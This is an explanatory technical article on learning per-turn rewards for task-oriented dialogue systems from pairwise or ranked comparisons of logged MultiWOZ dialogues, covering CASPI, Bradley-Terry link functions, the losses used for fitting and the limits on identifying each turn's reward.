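# Learning per-turn reward functions from pairwise preferences over logged dialogues

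## Background: whole-dialogue judgements and turn-by-turn training

A task-oriented dialogue system is a program that helps a person do something through conversation, such as book a train or find a hotel. Developers usually train these systems on recorded conversations between people. The recordings contain all of the clerk's replies but no labels showing which ones mattered. Judging a whole conversation is easier, because a reader can check whether the traveller got the right ticket and can often say which of two conversations went better. Learning a per-turn reward function from pairwise preferences means using many such comparisons to learn a score for each reply, so that training can reinforce some replies more than others.

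The central method in dialogue research is CASPI (causal-aware safe policy improvement), which Ramachandran, Hashimoto and Xiong designed to work from a fixed set of recorded conversations in *Causal-aware Safe Policy Improvement for Task-oriented dialogue* (2021). Paul Christiano and colleagues had learned rewards from comparisons in 2017, but their agents kept acting during training, which produced new behaviour to compare. *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) later extended CASPI from pairs of dialogues to larger groups.

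### A train booking in four turns

Ramachandran and colleagues explain the problem with a short conversation from MultiWOZ 2.0, a collection of written dialogues released for research (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, *MultiWOZ*, 2018). One person plays a tourist and another plays a clerk at an information centre. The tourist follows a user goal, a set of instructions that the clerk never sees. In this conversation, the goal is to travel from Cambridge to Broxbourne on a Sunday, leave after nine, and book for eight people. The tourist first asks for a train to Broxbourne after nine, and the clerk replies four times before the conversation ends.

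| Turn | What the clerk's reply does | Dialogue acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks which day the user wants to travel | request the day |
| 2 | Offers a particular train and asks whether to book it | offer a booking, with departure time and train number |
| 3 | Confirms the tickets, gives a reference number, asks whether the user needs anything else | confirm the booking, with reference and number of people; invite further requests |
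| 4 | Wishes the user a good trip | welcome; goodbye |

The right-hand column contains dialogue acts, which are coded summaries of what a reply does, leaving out its wording. The data also include a belief state for each turn, which records what the user has asked for so far. After the first message it holds a destination and a time, and after the second it also holds the day. The belief state can differ from the goal. In this conversation, the goal includes Cambridge as the starting point, but the user never types it.

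Suppose a judge reads the exchange and calls it a success. The judge may be a person, a scoring rule or, more recently, a language model. In *SpeakRL* (2025), a model checks each dialogue against the user's goal and returns one verdict. In every case the verdict covers all four replies at once. The third reply secured the tickets, and the traveller would have had them without the fourth. But a dialogue system produces one reply at a time, and training has to adjust it the same way.

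### Reinforcement learning on recorded conversations

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding what it does, and its terms apply to dialogue with little change. The *action* is the system's reply, either as text or as dialogue acts. The *state* is the situation in which the system replies. For Feng and colleagues, it consists of everything both sides have written so far and the user's goal. The system cannot see the goal, so its *policy*, the rule it uses to choose replies, assigns probabilities to possible replies from the dialogue history alone. A *reward* is a number for one action in one state. A *trajectory* is the complete dialogue, written as a sequence of states and actions. A *turn*, or timestep, is one system reply and the state in which it was given.

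Training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(hₜ, aₜ, g) ]

Here π is the policy, hₜ the history before reply t, aₜ the reply, g the goal and R the reward function. E is the average over goals, user responses and the policy's random choices. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward three turns away is multiplied by 0.9³ = 0.729. At γ = 1 later rewards count in full, and at γ = 0 only the current turn's reward counts. A dialogue's total reward, which is used to compare it with another, is the undiscounted sum of its per-turn rewards.

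In ordinary, or online, reinforcement learning, the system tries out its current policy, observes the results and adjusts. For dialogue, that would mean trying a half-trained system on real users, which Feng and colleagues regard as mostly impractical. Offline reinforcement learning starts from logged data, here conversations recorded earlier, which the learner cannot add to. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines it as training on data collected once by a behaviour policy, possibly unknown, and deploying the new policy only after training. In MultiWOZ, the behaviour policy is a crowd of human clerks.

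The restriction leaves the learner with less information. The log shows that the clerk asked for the day and that the user answered, but not what the user would have done if the clerk had listed every train to Broxbourne. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview, points out that an offline learner cannot check its guesses about such untried replies by trying them. The finished policy will also encounter situations that are not in the log. How serious these problems are depends on coverage, the extent to which the logged data contain the situations and replies that a new policy would produce.

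### Why copying the clerk is not enough

The simplest way to use a log is to train the policy to imitate it. Behaviour cloning, the basic form of imitation learning, raises the probability that the policy gives to each reply the clerk wrote. It does this by minimising the sum of −log π(aₜ | hₜ) over all logged turns. Every turn has equal weight in this sum, so the goodbye counts as much as the booking.

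Ramachandran and colleagues also argue that goodbyes take a large share of the "gradient budget", meaning the corrections that training makes to the model's parameters. Almost every conversation ends with a goodbye of some kind, while any specific offer or booking is rarer. The researchers do not measure this share, and it would shrink as the model learns to predict goodbyes well, because the corrections from them become small. The equal weights, however, follow directly from the formula.

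Copying also gives good and bad clerks equal weight. Budzianowski and colleagues found that some of their dialogues ended before the user's task was complete. They excluded these from the validation and test sets but not from the training set, so a model that imitates the training set also imitates the unfinished dialogues. A reward for each turn could be used to weight turns differently, if someone can work out what the reward should be.

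### Why one reward at the end is a weak signal

Feng and colleagues describe the usual reward as a hand-written function that indicates only whether the system has reached the user's goal. Such a reward is *sparse* because it gives no separate information about most turns.

Suppose the booking earns a reward of 1 when the conversation closes and nothing before that. With no discount, the reward still to come is 1 at each of the four turns, so the four replies get equal credit regardless of what they did. With γ = 0.9, the figures are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the goodbye ranks first only because it comes last.

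With enough dialogues, a learner could in principle work out which replies helped, since useful replies appear more often in successes than in failures, but it may need a very large number. Ramachandran and colleagues note that the chance of reaching any reward falls exponentially with the length of the episode. If a learner finds an adequate reply half the time and needs one at every turn, it completes one in 16 four-turn dialogues but only one in 8,192 thirteen-turn dialogues. An online learner can keep trying, but an offline learner has only a finite log. If competent clerks produced that log, most of its dialogues succeed, leaving few failures for comparison.

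Trying several alternatives at each turn would directly separate the effects of individual replies, but the number of conversations grows exponentially with the number of turns. Three alternatives at each of four turns give 81 branches. *MICA* (2026), a study of emotional-support dialogue, rejects the approach for this reason, and it is impossible with a fixed log.

Language models have become far more capable since CASPI, but it is still hard to tell which step deserves credit for an outcome. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveyed 69 papers on this problem, all from January 2024 or later. Agents that browse the web or write code now take ten to a hundred turns or more, and dozens of correct steps after a mistake at turn 3 can receive the same penalty as the mistake. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, make the same complaint about failed attempts, which may contain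 many useful actions.

A common training method samples several attempts at one task, scores each at its end, and credits every part of an attempt with that attempt's score relative to the group average. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) describes this signal as "temporally flat" because a useful question, a mistake and its later repair all receive the same credit. If all the attempts in a group fail, or all succeed, every score equals the average and the group provides no training signal.

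A turn-level reward does not always beat a whole-dialogue one. In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-14B on simulated retail service, where a program checks the final state of a database. The untrained model scored 0.522 on held-out tasks. A pass-or-fail reward at the end lowered the average over five runs to 0.484, while a graded reward for partial progress, with the same credit for every turn, raised it to 0.563. When they moved that credit onto the turns where the database visibly changed, the score fell to 0.510. Moving it onto random turns gave a similarly low score.

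Their explanation is that success required a chain of five to eight steps, most of them look-ups that earned no credit because they change nothing in the database, even though an order must be found before it can be exchanged. These experiments cover only a first round of training, and the turn-level credit came from database changes, not from comparisons of dialogues. They still set a standard for any per-turn reward, which has to credit the preparatory turns as well as the decisive one. The question about the day in the train booking is one such preparatory turn.

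### MultiWOZ 2.0 and its measures

Most of the evidence on CASPI and its successors comes from MultiWOZ 2.0, which has 10,438 dialogues, with 8,438 for training and 1,000 each for validation and test. They cover seven domains: restaurants, hotels, attractions, trains, taxis, hospitals and police. The hospital and police domains have few dialogues, and *Improving Limited Labeled Dialogue State Tracking with Self-Supervision* (2020) notes that they occur only in the training set. About two thirds of the dialogues involve more than one domain. Budzianowski and colleagues count messages from both sides as turns and report 113,556 turns in the training set, so roughly 57,000 of these are clerks' replies.

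The 1,249 crowd workers used a "Wizard of Oz" setup, in which a person plays the part of the machine. Software generated each user goal at random from a template. Some goals included a request that the database could not satisfy and an alternative to fall back on. The clerk entered the user's wishes in a web form to search the database, and the contents of that form became the belief state. The belief state therefore records what the clerk searched for, which may differ from what the user meant. Other workers later labelled the dialogue acts, using a list of 13 types. Nearly 60% of turns contain more than one act, as the third reply in the train booking does.

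Three measures score a system's replies. Nekvinda and Dušek (2021), in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, spell out the rules:

- Inform is the percentage of dialogues in which, for every domain in the goal, the last venue or train that the system offered meets the user's constraints.
- Success is the percentage that pass Inform and in which the system also supplied every detail the user had to obtain, such as a phone number.
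- BLEU measures how many short word sequences a reply shares with the clerk's own. Researchers use it as a gauge of fluency, but it is a crude one, since a dialogue allows many good replies and the log contains only one.

Researchers usually summarise results with the combined score, (Inform + Success) × 0.5 + BLEU. Among the first baselines of Budzianowski and colleagues, the one with the best Success rate scored 71.33 on Inform, 60.96 on Success and 18.9 on BLEU, for a combined score of about 85. By 2026 the combined score had reached 120.59, with a system built on GPT-5.1 and described in *DarwinTOD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

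Scores from different papers are only loosely comparable. When Nekvinda and Dušek rescored 13 systems with a single script, one system's Inform rate fell from the published 76.3 to 57.9. The test set includes only dialogues in which the user's task was complete, yet the clerks' own replies scored 93.7 on Inform and 90.9 on Success, so some of the shortfall from 100 must come from measurement error.

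The standard test also has no live user, which matters more for learning rewards. After the system replies, the next user message comes from the log, regardless of the reply. If a system answers the first message in the train booking with a remark about the weather, the next user message still gives the day of travel.

Under these rules, the four replies affect different scores. Inform depends on the second reply, which gives the train's number, and Success also depends on the third, which gives the booking reference. The first reply, which asks about the day, can affect only BLEU, because the answer arrives even if the clerk doesn't ask. The goodbye at the end can also affect only BLEU. The reward function that Ramachandran and colleagues learned from comparisons of such scores gives the four replies 0.0614, 0.1298, 0.2295 and 0.0249, in order. The booking's reward is about nine times the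 goodbye's, which is roughly what a human reader would expect. The first reply's low reward is probably due partly to the scoring, since a clerk serving a real traveller could not have booked the right train without learning the day.

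## How a comparison of two dialogues becomes a reward for every turn

A neural network produced these rewards for the four replies in the train booking after training on judgements of whole dialogues, not on reward labels for individual replies. The network scores one turn at a time, but its training error depends only on the sum of the scores in each dialogue, so a judgement of a whole dialogue can adjust the scores of its turns.

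### From turn scores to a probability

CASPI's reward network takes the user's goal, the belief state and the system's reply as its inputs. Its last step is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The output is the per-turn reward R(sₜ, aₜ, g), for state s, reply a and goal g. Adding these up gives the total reward of a dialogue τ:

R(τ) = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, g)

For the train booking, the total is 0.0614 + 0.1298 + 0.2295 + 0.0249 = 0.4456. A preference model then turns the totals of two dialogues into the probability that the first is the better one:

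P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = φ(R(τ₁)) / [φ(R(τ₁)) + φ(R(τ₂))]

The sign ≻ means "is better than", and φ is the link function. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the exponential link:

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = exp R(τ₁) / [exp R(τ₁) + exp R(τ₂)]

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for analysing paired comparisons. Dividing the top and bottom by exp R(τ₁) gives 1 / (1 + exp(R(τ₂) − R(τ₁))), so the probability depends only on the difference between the two totals. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

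Comparing dialogues in pairs also makes probabilities easier to compute, because the sum used to normalize them has only two terms, one for each dialogue. In an older approach, which Ramachandran and colleagues trace to 2008, the probability of a trajectory grows exponentially with its total reward, and computing it requires dividing by a sum over every possible trajectory.

In the conference version of the CASPI paper, Ramachandran, Hashimoto and Xiong (2022), in *[CASPI] Causal-aware Safe Policy Improvement for Task-oriented Dialogue*, consider both the exponential link and the identity link, φ(x) = x, and report that the identity works best. It gives

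P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = R(τ₁) / [R(τ₁) + R(τ₂)]

This is a valid probability only if the totals are positive, which the sigmoid guarantees.

Suppose a rival dialogue for the same train booking has a total reward of 0.30. The identity link gives the original dialogue a probability of 0.4456 / 0.7456, or about 0.60. The exponential link gives about 0.54. The two also react differently when both totals change:

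| Link | Totals 0.4456 and 0.30 | Both doubled | Both raised by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.598 | 0.598 | 0.527 |
| Exponential | 0.536 | 0.572 | 0.536 |

The identity link depends on the ratio of the totals, so the absolute size of the rewards has no effect and only each turn's share matters. The booking has 51.5% of the total, the offer 29.1%, the question about the day 13.8% and the goodbye 5.6%.

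Under the exponential link, a turn's share of the total reward means little, because adding 0.1 to every turn's reward would change the shares but no predictions, as long as the two dialogues have the same number of turns. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues shift and rescale their learned rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation before using them.

### Fitting the probabilities to labels

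Training compares the predicted probability with a label. The label gives a share μ₁ to the first dialogue and μ₂ = 1 − μ₁ to the second, and the error is the cross-entropy:

L = −[μ₁ log P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) + μ₂ log P(τ₂ ≻ τ₁)]

For a clear win, μ₁ is 1 and the error is −log P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂), which is large if the network gave the winner a low probability. The training program draws a pair, computes the error, adjusts the network's parameters to reduce it, and repeats until the error stops falling. After training, the preference model is no longer needed, because the network can score any single turn without a second dialogue to compare it with.

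Christiano and colleagues had people compare pairs of short clips. They labeled the preferred clip 1 and the other 0, or each one half for a tie, and dropped pairs that people could not compare. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05. This adjustment limits the effect of a single mistake. If two clips' total rewards differ by 5 and a person picks the one with the lower total, the error is about 5.0 with the plain formula and about 2.9 with the adjusted one.

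In CASPI, most labels come from a scoring rule. Each dialogue has a score M, which is Inform + Success + λ × BLEU, where λ sets the weight of BLEU. The label is

μ₁ = M₁ / (M₁ + M₂)

This is a soft label because it records how strongly the score favours one dialogue. With λ = 2, M is twice the combined score, so the combined score gives the same labels. A dialogue that passes both Inform and Success with a BLEU of 20 has a combined score of 120. With the same BLEU, a dialogue that passes only Inform scores 70, and one that fails both scores 20. The label is 0.63 for 120 against 70 and 0.86 for 120 against 20, which still leaves 0.14 for the dialogue that fails both.

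### What one comparison changes

How does a label for the whole dialogue reach a single turn? The answer comes from the gradient, the rate at which the error changes when one turn's reward changes. Write P₁ for the predicted probability that the first dialogue is better. The total is a plain sum, so raising any turn's reward by a small amount raises the total by the same amount. The gradients are therefore:

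| Link | Any turn in the first dialogue | Any turn in the second dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | P₁ − μ₁ | μ₁ − P₁ |
| Identity | (P₁ − μ₁) / R(τ₁) | (μ₁ − P₁) / R(τ₂) |

None of these expressions contains the turn number or anything about the reply. Suppose the train booking dialogue scores 120 and its rival scores 60, so the label is 0.667. Under the exponential link, the comparison pushes all four rewards in the booking dialogue up with a strength of 0.130 and all the rewards in the rival down with the same strength. Under the identity link, the upward push is 0.155 and the downward push is 0.230. Under both links, the reward for the goodbye gets the same push as the reward for the booking.

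The sigmoid complicates this slightly because it is flatter where its output is near 0. A small change in the network's raw output moves a reward of 0.2295 about seven times as far as a reward of 0.0249. That difference depends only on the rewards the network has already learned, not on the new comparison.

Turns get different rewards because a single network scores all of them. When a comparison raises the reward for confirming a booking, it also raises the reward for similar confirmations in other dialogues. Confirmed bookings occur more often in the dialogues with higher scores, so over many comparisons their reward is raised more often than it is lowered. Goodbyes occur on both sides of most comparisons, so the increases and decreases in their reward mostly cancel.

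Under the exponential link, the updates to a turn that appears in both dialogues can cancel exactly. If both dialogues contain the same goodbye in the same situation, the comparison pushes its reward up by 0.130 through one dialogue and down by 0.130 through the other. Comparing two dialogues that differ only in the third reply therefore changes the network only through the two versions of that reply.

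Under the identity link, the goodbye in this example gets a net downward push of about 0.075. Adding the same reward to both totals brings their ratio closer to 1, but matching the label requires a ratio of 2, so training lowers the shared reward to widen the ratio. If the label were milder than the prediction, the net push would be upward. The learned value of a goodbye therefore depends on the link function as well as on what goodbyes contribute to a conversation.

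Now suppose the rival dialogue has the same first, second and fourth replies as the train-booking dialogue, and that their rewards stay at the learned values, which add up to 0.2161. To match scores of 120 and 60, the rival's total must be half of 0.4456, or 0.2228. That leaves 0.0067 for its third reply, where the booking fails, compared with 0.2295 for the reply that makes the booking. In practice, the other three rewards change too, and it takes many different comparisons to determine them. Whether even unlimited comparisons could determine the reward for a single turn depends on how the dialogues vary.

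### The total reward after a perfect fit

For any one pair, the cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probability equals the label. Suppose the network achieves this for every pair. Under the identity link,

R(τ₁) / [R(τ₁) + R(τ₂)] = M₁ / (M₁ + M₂), so R(τ₁) / R(τ₂) = M₁ / M₂

If this holds for all pairs, total reward is proportional to the score: R(τ) = c × M(τ), for some positive constant c. Under the exponential link,

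exp(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)) = M₁ / M₂, so R(τ₁) − log M₁ = R(τ₂) − log M₂

Then R(τ) = log M(τ) + c, where c is the same for all dialogues connected by a chain of comparisons. If no such chain connects two groups of dialogues, each group can have a different constant.

A general result on the exponential link leads to the same conclusion. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that a Bradley-Terry model can match a set of preference probabilities exactly if and only if the odds for each pair have the form h(y) / h(y′), where h assigns each item a positive number. CASPI's soft labels have this form by construction, with M as h, so the score of each item is log M, up to a constant.

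The two links convert the same scores into different total rewards. For three dialogues with scores of 120, 60 and 30, the identity link gives totals in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, while the exponential link gives totals that fall in equal steps of log 2, or about 0.69. Under the exponential link, a drop in score from 120 to 110 reduces the total reward by 0.09, while a drop from 20 to 10 reduces it by 0.69. Under the identity link, both drops reduce it by the same amount. A policy trained on the exponential version would therefore gain relatively more from repairing very bad dialogues than from improving good ones.

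A sum of per-turn rewards often can't reproduce the score, though both results assume it can. Suppose the user wants a phone number and a postcode, and the clerk should give them in different turns. The dialogue passes Inform and has a BLEU of 20 whichever details the clerk gives. Success is all or nothing, so the combined score is 120 if the clerk gives both details and 70 if the clerk gives one or neither. CASPI's reward for a turn doesn't depend on the system's earlier replies, so each answer adds a fixed amount to the total. The totals for "both" and "neither" must then have the same sum as the totals for the two dialogues with only one detail. The actual scores sum to 190 (120 + 70) for the first pair and 140 (70 + 70) for the second, so CASPI's per-turn rewards can't reproduce them.

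Ramachandran and colleagues noticed another form of this difficulty, which is that the all-or-nothing rule would make the reward for one turn depend on what the system does later. They therefore also use a version of M in which Success is the fraction of requested details that the system supplied. The four combined scores become 120, 95, 95 and 70. Now 120 + 70 equals 95 + 95, so the identity link can fit the scores exactly. The exponential link still can't, because the logarithms of the scores would have to add up in the same way, and 120 × 70 is 8,400 while 95 × 95 is 9,025. This small mismatch could be one reason the identity link worked better in CASPI, but the researchers don't explain the result or report scores for the exponential link.

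When an exact fit is impossible, training produces a compromise. Pukdee and colleagues show that, for the exponential link, this compromise minimises the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The average weights each pair by how often it occurs in the data, so the choice of which dialogues to compare affects the learned rewards even if every label is correct.

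### Is this still preference learning?

In the usual CASPI set-up, a program computes M for each dialogue, turns the values for two dialogues into a label, and trains a network whose total reward ends up proportional to M. The comparison adds no information to the scores. Fitting the total reward to M directly would be simpler.

El Asri and her co-authors had done this for dialogue before CASPI. El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016), in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from recorded trajectories, each with one overall score from an expert. Their reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, and they choose the weights θ that minimise the squared error

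(1/n) Σᵢ (vᵢ − Σₜ γᵗ r_θ(sᵢₜ))²

where n is the number of dialogues, vᵢ is the score of dialogue i and r_θ(sᵢₜ) the reward for its state at turn t. Unlike CASPI's total reward, this sum discounts later turns. They argue that scores take less work than explicit comparisons and carry more information, because each score implicitly compares a dialogue with all the others. A thousand scores imply 499,500 comparisons.

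One test of the method used a system for scheduling appointments. Real users had rated 1,734 dialogues from 1 to 10, and a statistical model of those ratings scored new, simulated dialogues. The method learned a reward function from 1,500 of these, and a policy then trained on it in 5,000 further simulated dialogues. The policy's average score was 8.45, compared with 8.27 for a hand-written policy. The average length fell from 6.5 turns to 4.8, but the measure of task completion also fell, from 0.88 to 0.79. The learned reward evidently favored short dialogues, as the scoring model did. It is less clear whether real users would have preferred the result, because the same scoring model supplied both the training scores and the final evaluation.

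CASPI's loss is not identical to this kind of regression. Suppose that the learned total is close to a perfect fit, R(τᵢ) = c × Mᵢ × (1 + εᵢ), where εᵢ is a small relative error. Under the identity link, the extra cross-entropy for a pair is approximately

½ μ₁ μ₂ (ε₁ − ε₂)²

If both totals are 10% too high, the errors cancel and there is no penalty. If only one is 10% too high, the penalty is the same whichever one it is. In a least-squares fit, a 10% error on a score of 120 is penalized 36 times as much as a 10% error on a score of 20. CASPI is closer to a regression of log R on log M, using differences between dialogues. It penalizes a wrong overall scale less than least squares does, and gives more weight to relative accuracy among poor dialogues.

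These differences in how errors count may not matter much in practice. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, a 2025 paper on reward models for language models, proves that reducing the squared error of predicted scores also reduces an upper bound on the error in ordering pairs. Lowering this bound does not guarantee better ordering in every case, but it makes a good regression unlikely to produce a bad ranking. Neither Ramachandran and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues include a least-squares fit among their baselines, so their results cannot show that comparisons were necessary.

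The case for preference learning is much stronger when no trustworthy score exists. A person can say which of two dialogues went better without scoring either, and the same loss can use that judgement as a label of 1 or 0. Least squares would need a score for each dialogue. In a small experiment, Ramachandran and colleagues combined human judgements of 40 dialogues with labels from the automatic score.

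Even when people give numerical ratings, it can be better to convert them into comparisons. In *Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control*, Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami (2012) converted annotated dialogue ratings into pairwise preferences before learning a reward function, and they report that this did better than the competing algorithms they tried. One reason to expect this is that a 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 is better than a 3, but not twice as good in any meaningful sense. CASPI's formula would give this pair a soft label of 6/9, or 0.67. If the same scale ran from 0 to 6, the ratings would be 5 and 2 and the label would be 0.71, even though the order of the two dialogues would be the same.

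### Learning from more than two dialogues

For groups of N dialogues, Feng and colleagues adapted two losses from research on ranking search results, reasoning that a larger group gives the network more information at each training step. As in CASPI, all the dialogues in a group have the same number of turns. The researchers think dialogues of equal length probably involve tasks of similar complexity, which makes a preference among them more meaningful.

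RewardNet keeps the scores. It turns them into shares of the group's total score, turns the total rewards into shares through a link function, and compares the two with cross-entropy:

L = −Σᵢ [Mᵢ / Σₖ Mₖ] × log[φ(R(τᵢ)) / Σₖ φ(R(τₖ))]

With a third dialogue whose total reward is 0.15 added to the earlier two, the predicted shares under the identity link are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. Scores of 120, 60 and 60 give target shares of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Training then lowers the second total and raises the third, leaving the first almost unchanged. With N = 2 and the identity link, RewardNet's loss is the same as CASPI's. For larger groups, the fit is still perfect when total reward is proportional to score, so any advantage over pairs has to come from how training reaches that fit or from how errors average out.

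RewardMLE discards the scores and keeps only their order. It uses the Plackett-Luce model, which builds a ranking one choice at a time. The model picks the best dialogue from the whole group, then the best of those left, and so on. With the dialogues numbered from best to worst, the probability of the observed order is

P(order) = Πᵢ [φ(R(τᵢ)) / Σₖ≥ᵢ φ(R(τₖ))]

and the loss is −log P(order). For totals of 0.4456, 0.30 and 0.15 with the exponential link, the first choice has a probability of 0.383 and the second 0.537. The last dialogue is then the only one left. The whole order has a probability of 0.206, only a little above the 0.167 that random guessing would give. Training raises it by spreading the totals further apart.

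With two dialogues, RewardMLE reduces to the ordinary pairwise loss with a label of 1 for the winner. A soft label of 0.67 is fit best by one particular gap between the dialogues' total rewards, but with a label of 1 the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. For four-turn dialogues with rewards between 0 and 1, the gap cannot exceed 4, so the predicted probability under the exponential link cannot exceed 0.982. Before it reaches that limit, the network has to reconcile the order in one group of dialogues with the order in others. The totals still rank the dialogues, but the gap no longer measures how far apart their scores were. If several people judge the same pair and disagree, their votes restore some of that information. When three out of four prefer the first dialogue, the best gap under the exponential link is log 3, or about 1.1.

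Feng and colleagues also tried link functions of the form φ(x) = xᵖ, with p from 1 to 4. A higher power exaggerates differences between totals. Totals of 0.4456 and 0.30 give a preference probability of 0.60 at p = 1 and 0.69 at p = 2. With these links, a perfect fit in RewardNet makes total reward proportional to the p-th root of the score. For dialogue systems trained with RewardMLE, every link they tried gave a combined score of at least 104. The square gave 106.77 and the exponential 106.40. That gap is too small to show which link is better, because five runs of a closely related system that differed only in random seed ranged from 105.72 to 107.61.

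A more recent statistics paper, *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026), argues that any curve fixed in advance may be wrong for the data. Its method learns the curve that turns a difference in strength into a probability, together with the strengths. The paper deals with players, each of whom has a single strength. In a dialogue model, the network would have to use the same labels to learn both the curve and how to divide each dialogue's total among its turns, which is harder.

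Rank order is safer to use than scores when the order is reliable but the gaps between scores are not. Feng and colleagues suggest RewardMLE for inaccurate scores, describing it as less sensitive to small errors. This is true of errors that leave the order unchanged. For example, a judge who is too generous to every dialogue, or who uses only the top half of a scale, distorts the soft labels but not the ranking.

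Ranking is riskier when two dialogues nearly tie. For example, two dialogues that both pass Inform and Success, with BLEU scores of 20 and 15, have combined scores of 120 and 115. The soft label is 0.51, close to a draw, but RewardMLE ranks the first above the second just as it would rank it above a dialogue that failed completely. Swapping the BLEU scores would move the soft label only from 0.51 to 0.49, but it would reverse the ranking. BLEU is a crude measure of a reply, so many of these reversals would be noise. Near-ties are common in a log where most dialogues succeed, and recording them as ties or leaving them out would be safer than ranking them.

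## What comparisons can and cannot establish about a single turn

The learned rewards for the train booking are 0.2295 for the reply that confirms the tickets and 0.0249 for the goodbye. Inferring these numbers from judgments about which dialogue went better requires four assumptions. First, the judgments must depend on a sum of turn rewards. Second, the order and timing of the turns must make no further difference. Third, the dialogues must vary enough to separate one kind of turn from another. Fourth, judges' disagreements and mistakes must occur at the rates that the preference model predicts.

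### Judging results and judging decisions

A judge may care about how well the clerk chose each reply as well as what the replies achieved. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two short clips of a vehicle that loses one point per step until it reaches its destination. The vehicle takes two steps towards the destination in the first clip and two steps away from it in the second. Both clips sum to −2, so the sum model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one, but most people would presumably prefer the first. The paper proposes that people judge by regret, which measures how far the decisions fell short of the best available ones.

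They tested this on 1,812 preferences from 50 people who had learned a delivery game. The average cross-entropy was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the sum and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 0.57, compared with 0.54 for the sum and 0.50 for guessing. The gap between the two models is modest, and with the larger training sets both led to near-optimal routes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the sum also remains appealing because learning a reward with it is simpler.

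The best defence of the sum is that whole dialogues run to the end, whereas the vehicle clips stop midway. People judge those clips largely by what might come next, and a finished dialogue has no next turn. Knox and colleagues show that the two models agree exactly when both trajectories start in the same situation, run to the end and involve no chance. Two complete dialogues for the same goal meet the first two conditions, but real users introduce chance. If a clerk guesses that the tourist wants to travel on Sunday and happens to be right, someone judging the result would credit the guess, while someone judging the decision would mark it down.

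A sum of turn rewards often can't reproduce the all-or-nothing Success rule in CASPI's automatic score. Regret is not the problem there, because the score depends only on results.

A sum of per-turn rewards can reflect the order of turns because the reward network also receives the belief state. Confirming a booking, for example, can earn a lower reward before the day is known than after. The sum ignores order only where the network's inputs don't record it. Its treatment of timing is harder to defend, since a repair at turn 9 counts as much as the same repair at turn 2, even if the wait annoyed the user.

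### Counting requests, offers, bookings and goodbyes

Suppose a dialogue's value is the sum of the values of its turns, and there are only four kinds of turn. A request is worth 0.1, an offer 0.2, a booking 0.4 and a goodbye 0.1. The learner isn't given these values, but it has unlimited comparisons of four dialogues, enough to determine exactly how often judges prefer each dialogue to each of the others.

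| Dialogue | Requests | Offers | Bookings | Goodbyes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

Under the exponential link, the preference rates determine the differences between totals. B exceeds A by 0.1, which is the value of a request. C exceeds A by 0.2, the value of an offer, and A exceeds D by 0.4, the value of a booking. The goodbye is in every dialogue, so its value cancels from every difference. If it were worth 0.9, judges would still prefer A to D 60% of the time, and adding more dialogues with exactly one goodbye would not determine its value.

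Under the identity link, the rates determine the ratios between the dialogues' total rewards, here 8 : 9 : 10 : 4. An extra request adds one eighth of A's total, an extra offer adds two eighths, and the booking accounts for four eighths, which leaves one eighth for the goodbye. Only the overall scale is undetermined, because doubling all four rewards leaves the ratios unchanged.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) explains that the two links are the same model for single items. One link gives each item a positive strength, and the other uses the logarithm of that strength. The links differ for groups because adding strengths is different from adding their logarithms.

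The identity link's value for the goodbye is somewhat suspect. Suppose the labels come from scores of 80, 90, 100 and 40, which have the same ratios as the totals. If the scoring rule changes to give every dialogue another 20 points, the request, offer and booking are still worth 10, 20 and 40 points, but the goodbye rises from 10 to 30, although nothing about goodbyes has changed. The goodbye is the only turn that every dialogue contains, so its value includes any points that every dialogue receives.

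Sports statisticians face the same problem when they rate players from team results. *Ranking Individuals by Group Comparisons* (Huang, Lin and Weng, 2008) studies bridge matches with a model that sums the players' abilities and applies the exponential link. It proves that the best-fitting abilities are unique only if the line-ups vary in as many independent ways as there are players. The table has four kinds of turn but only three independent differences between dialogues, so it does not meet this condition.

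When players always appear on the same team, the results determine their total ability but not each player's. The same is true of turns. If every offer in the log led to exactly one booking, comparisons could show that the two together are worth 0.6, but not whether the split is 0.2 and 0.4 or 0.6 and 0. The identity link has the same limitation. Huang and colleagues add a small penalty on large abilities to force a unique answer. Here, the simplest such penalty would give the offer and the booking 0.3 each, and under the exponential link it would give the goodbye 0. These values would come from the penalty, though they might be mistaken for findings.

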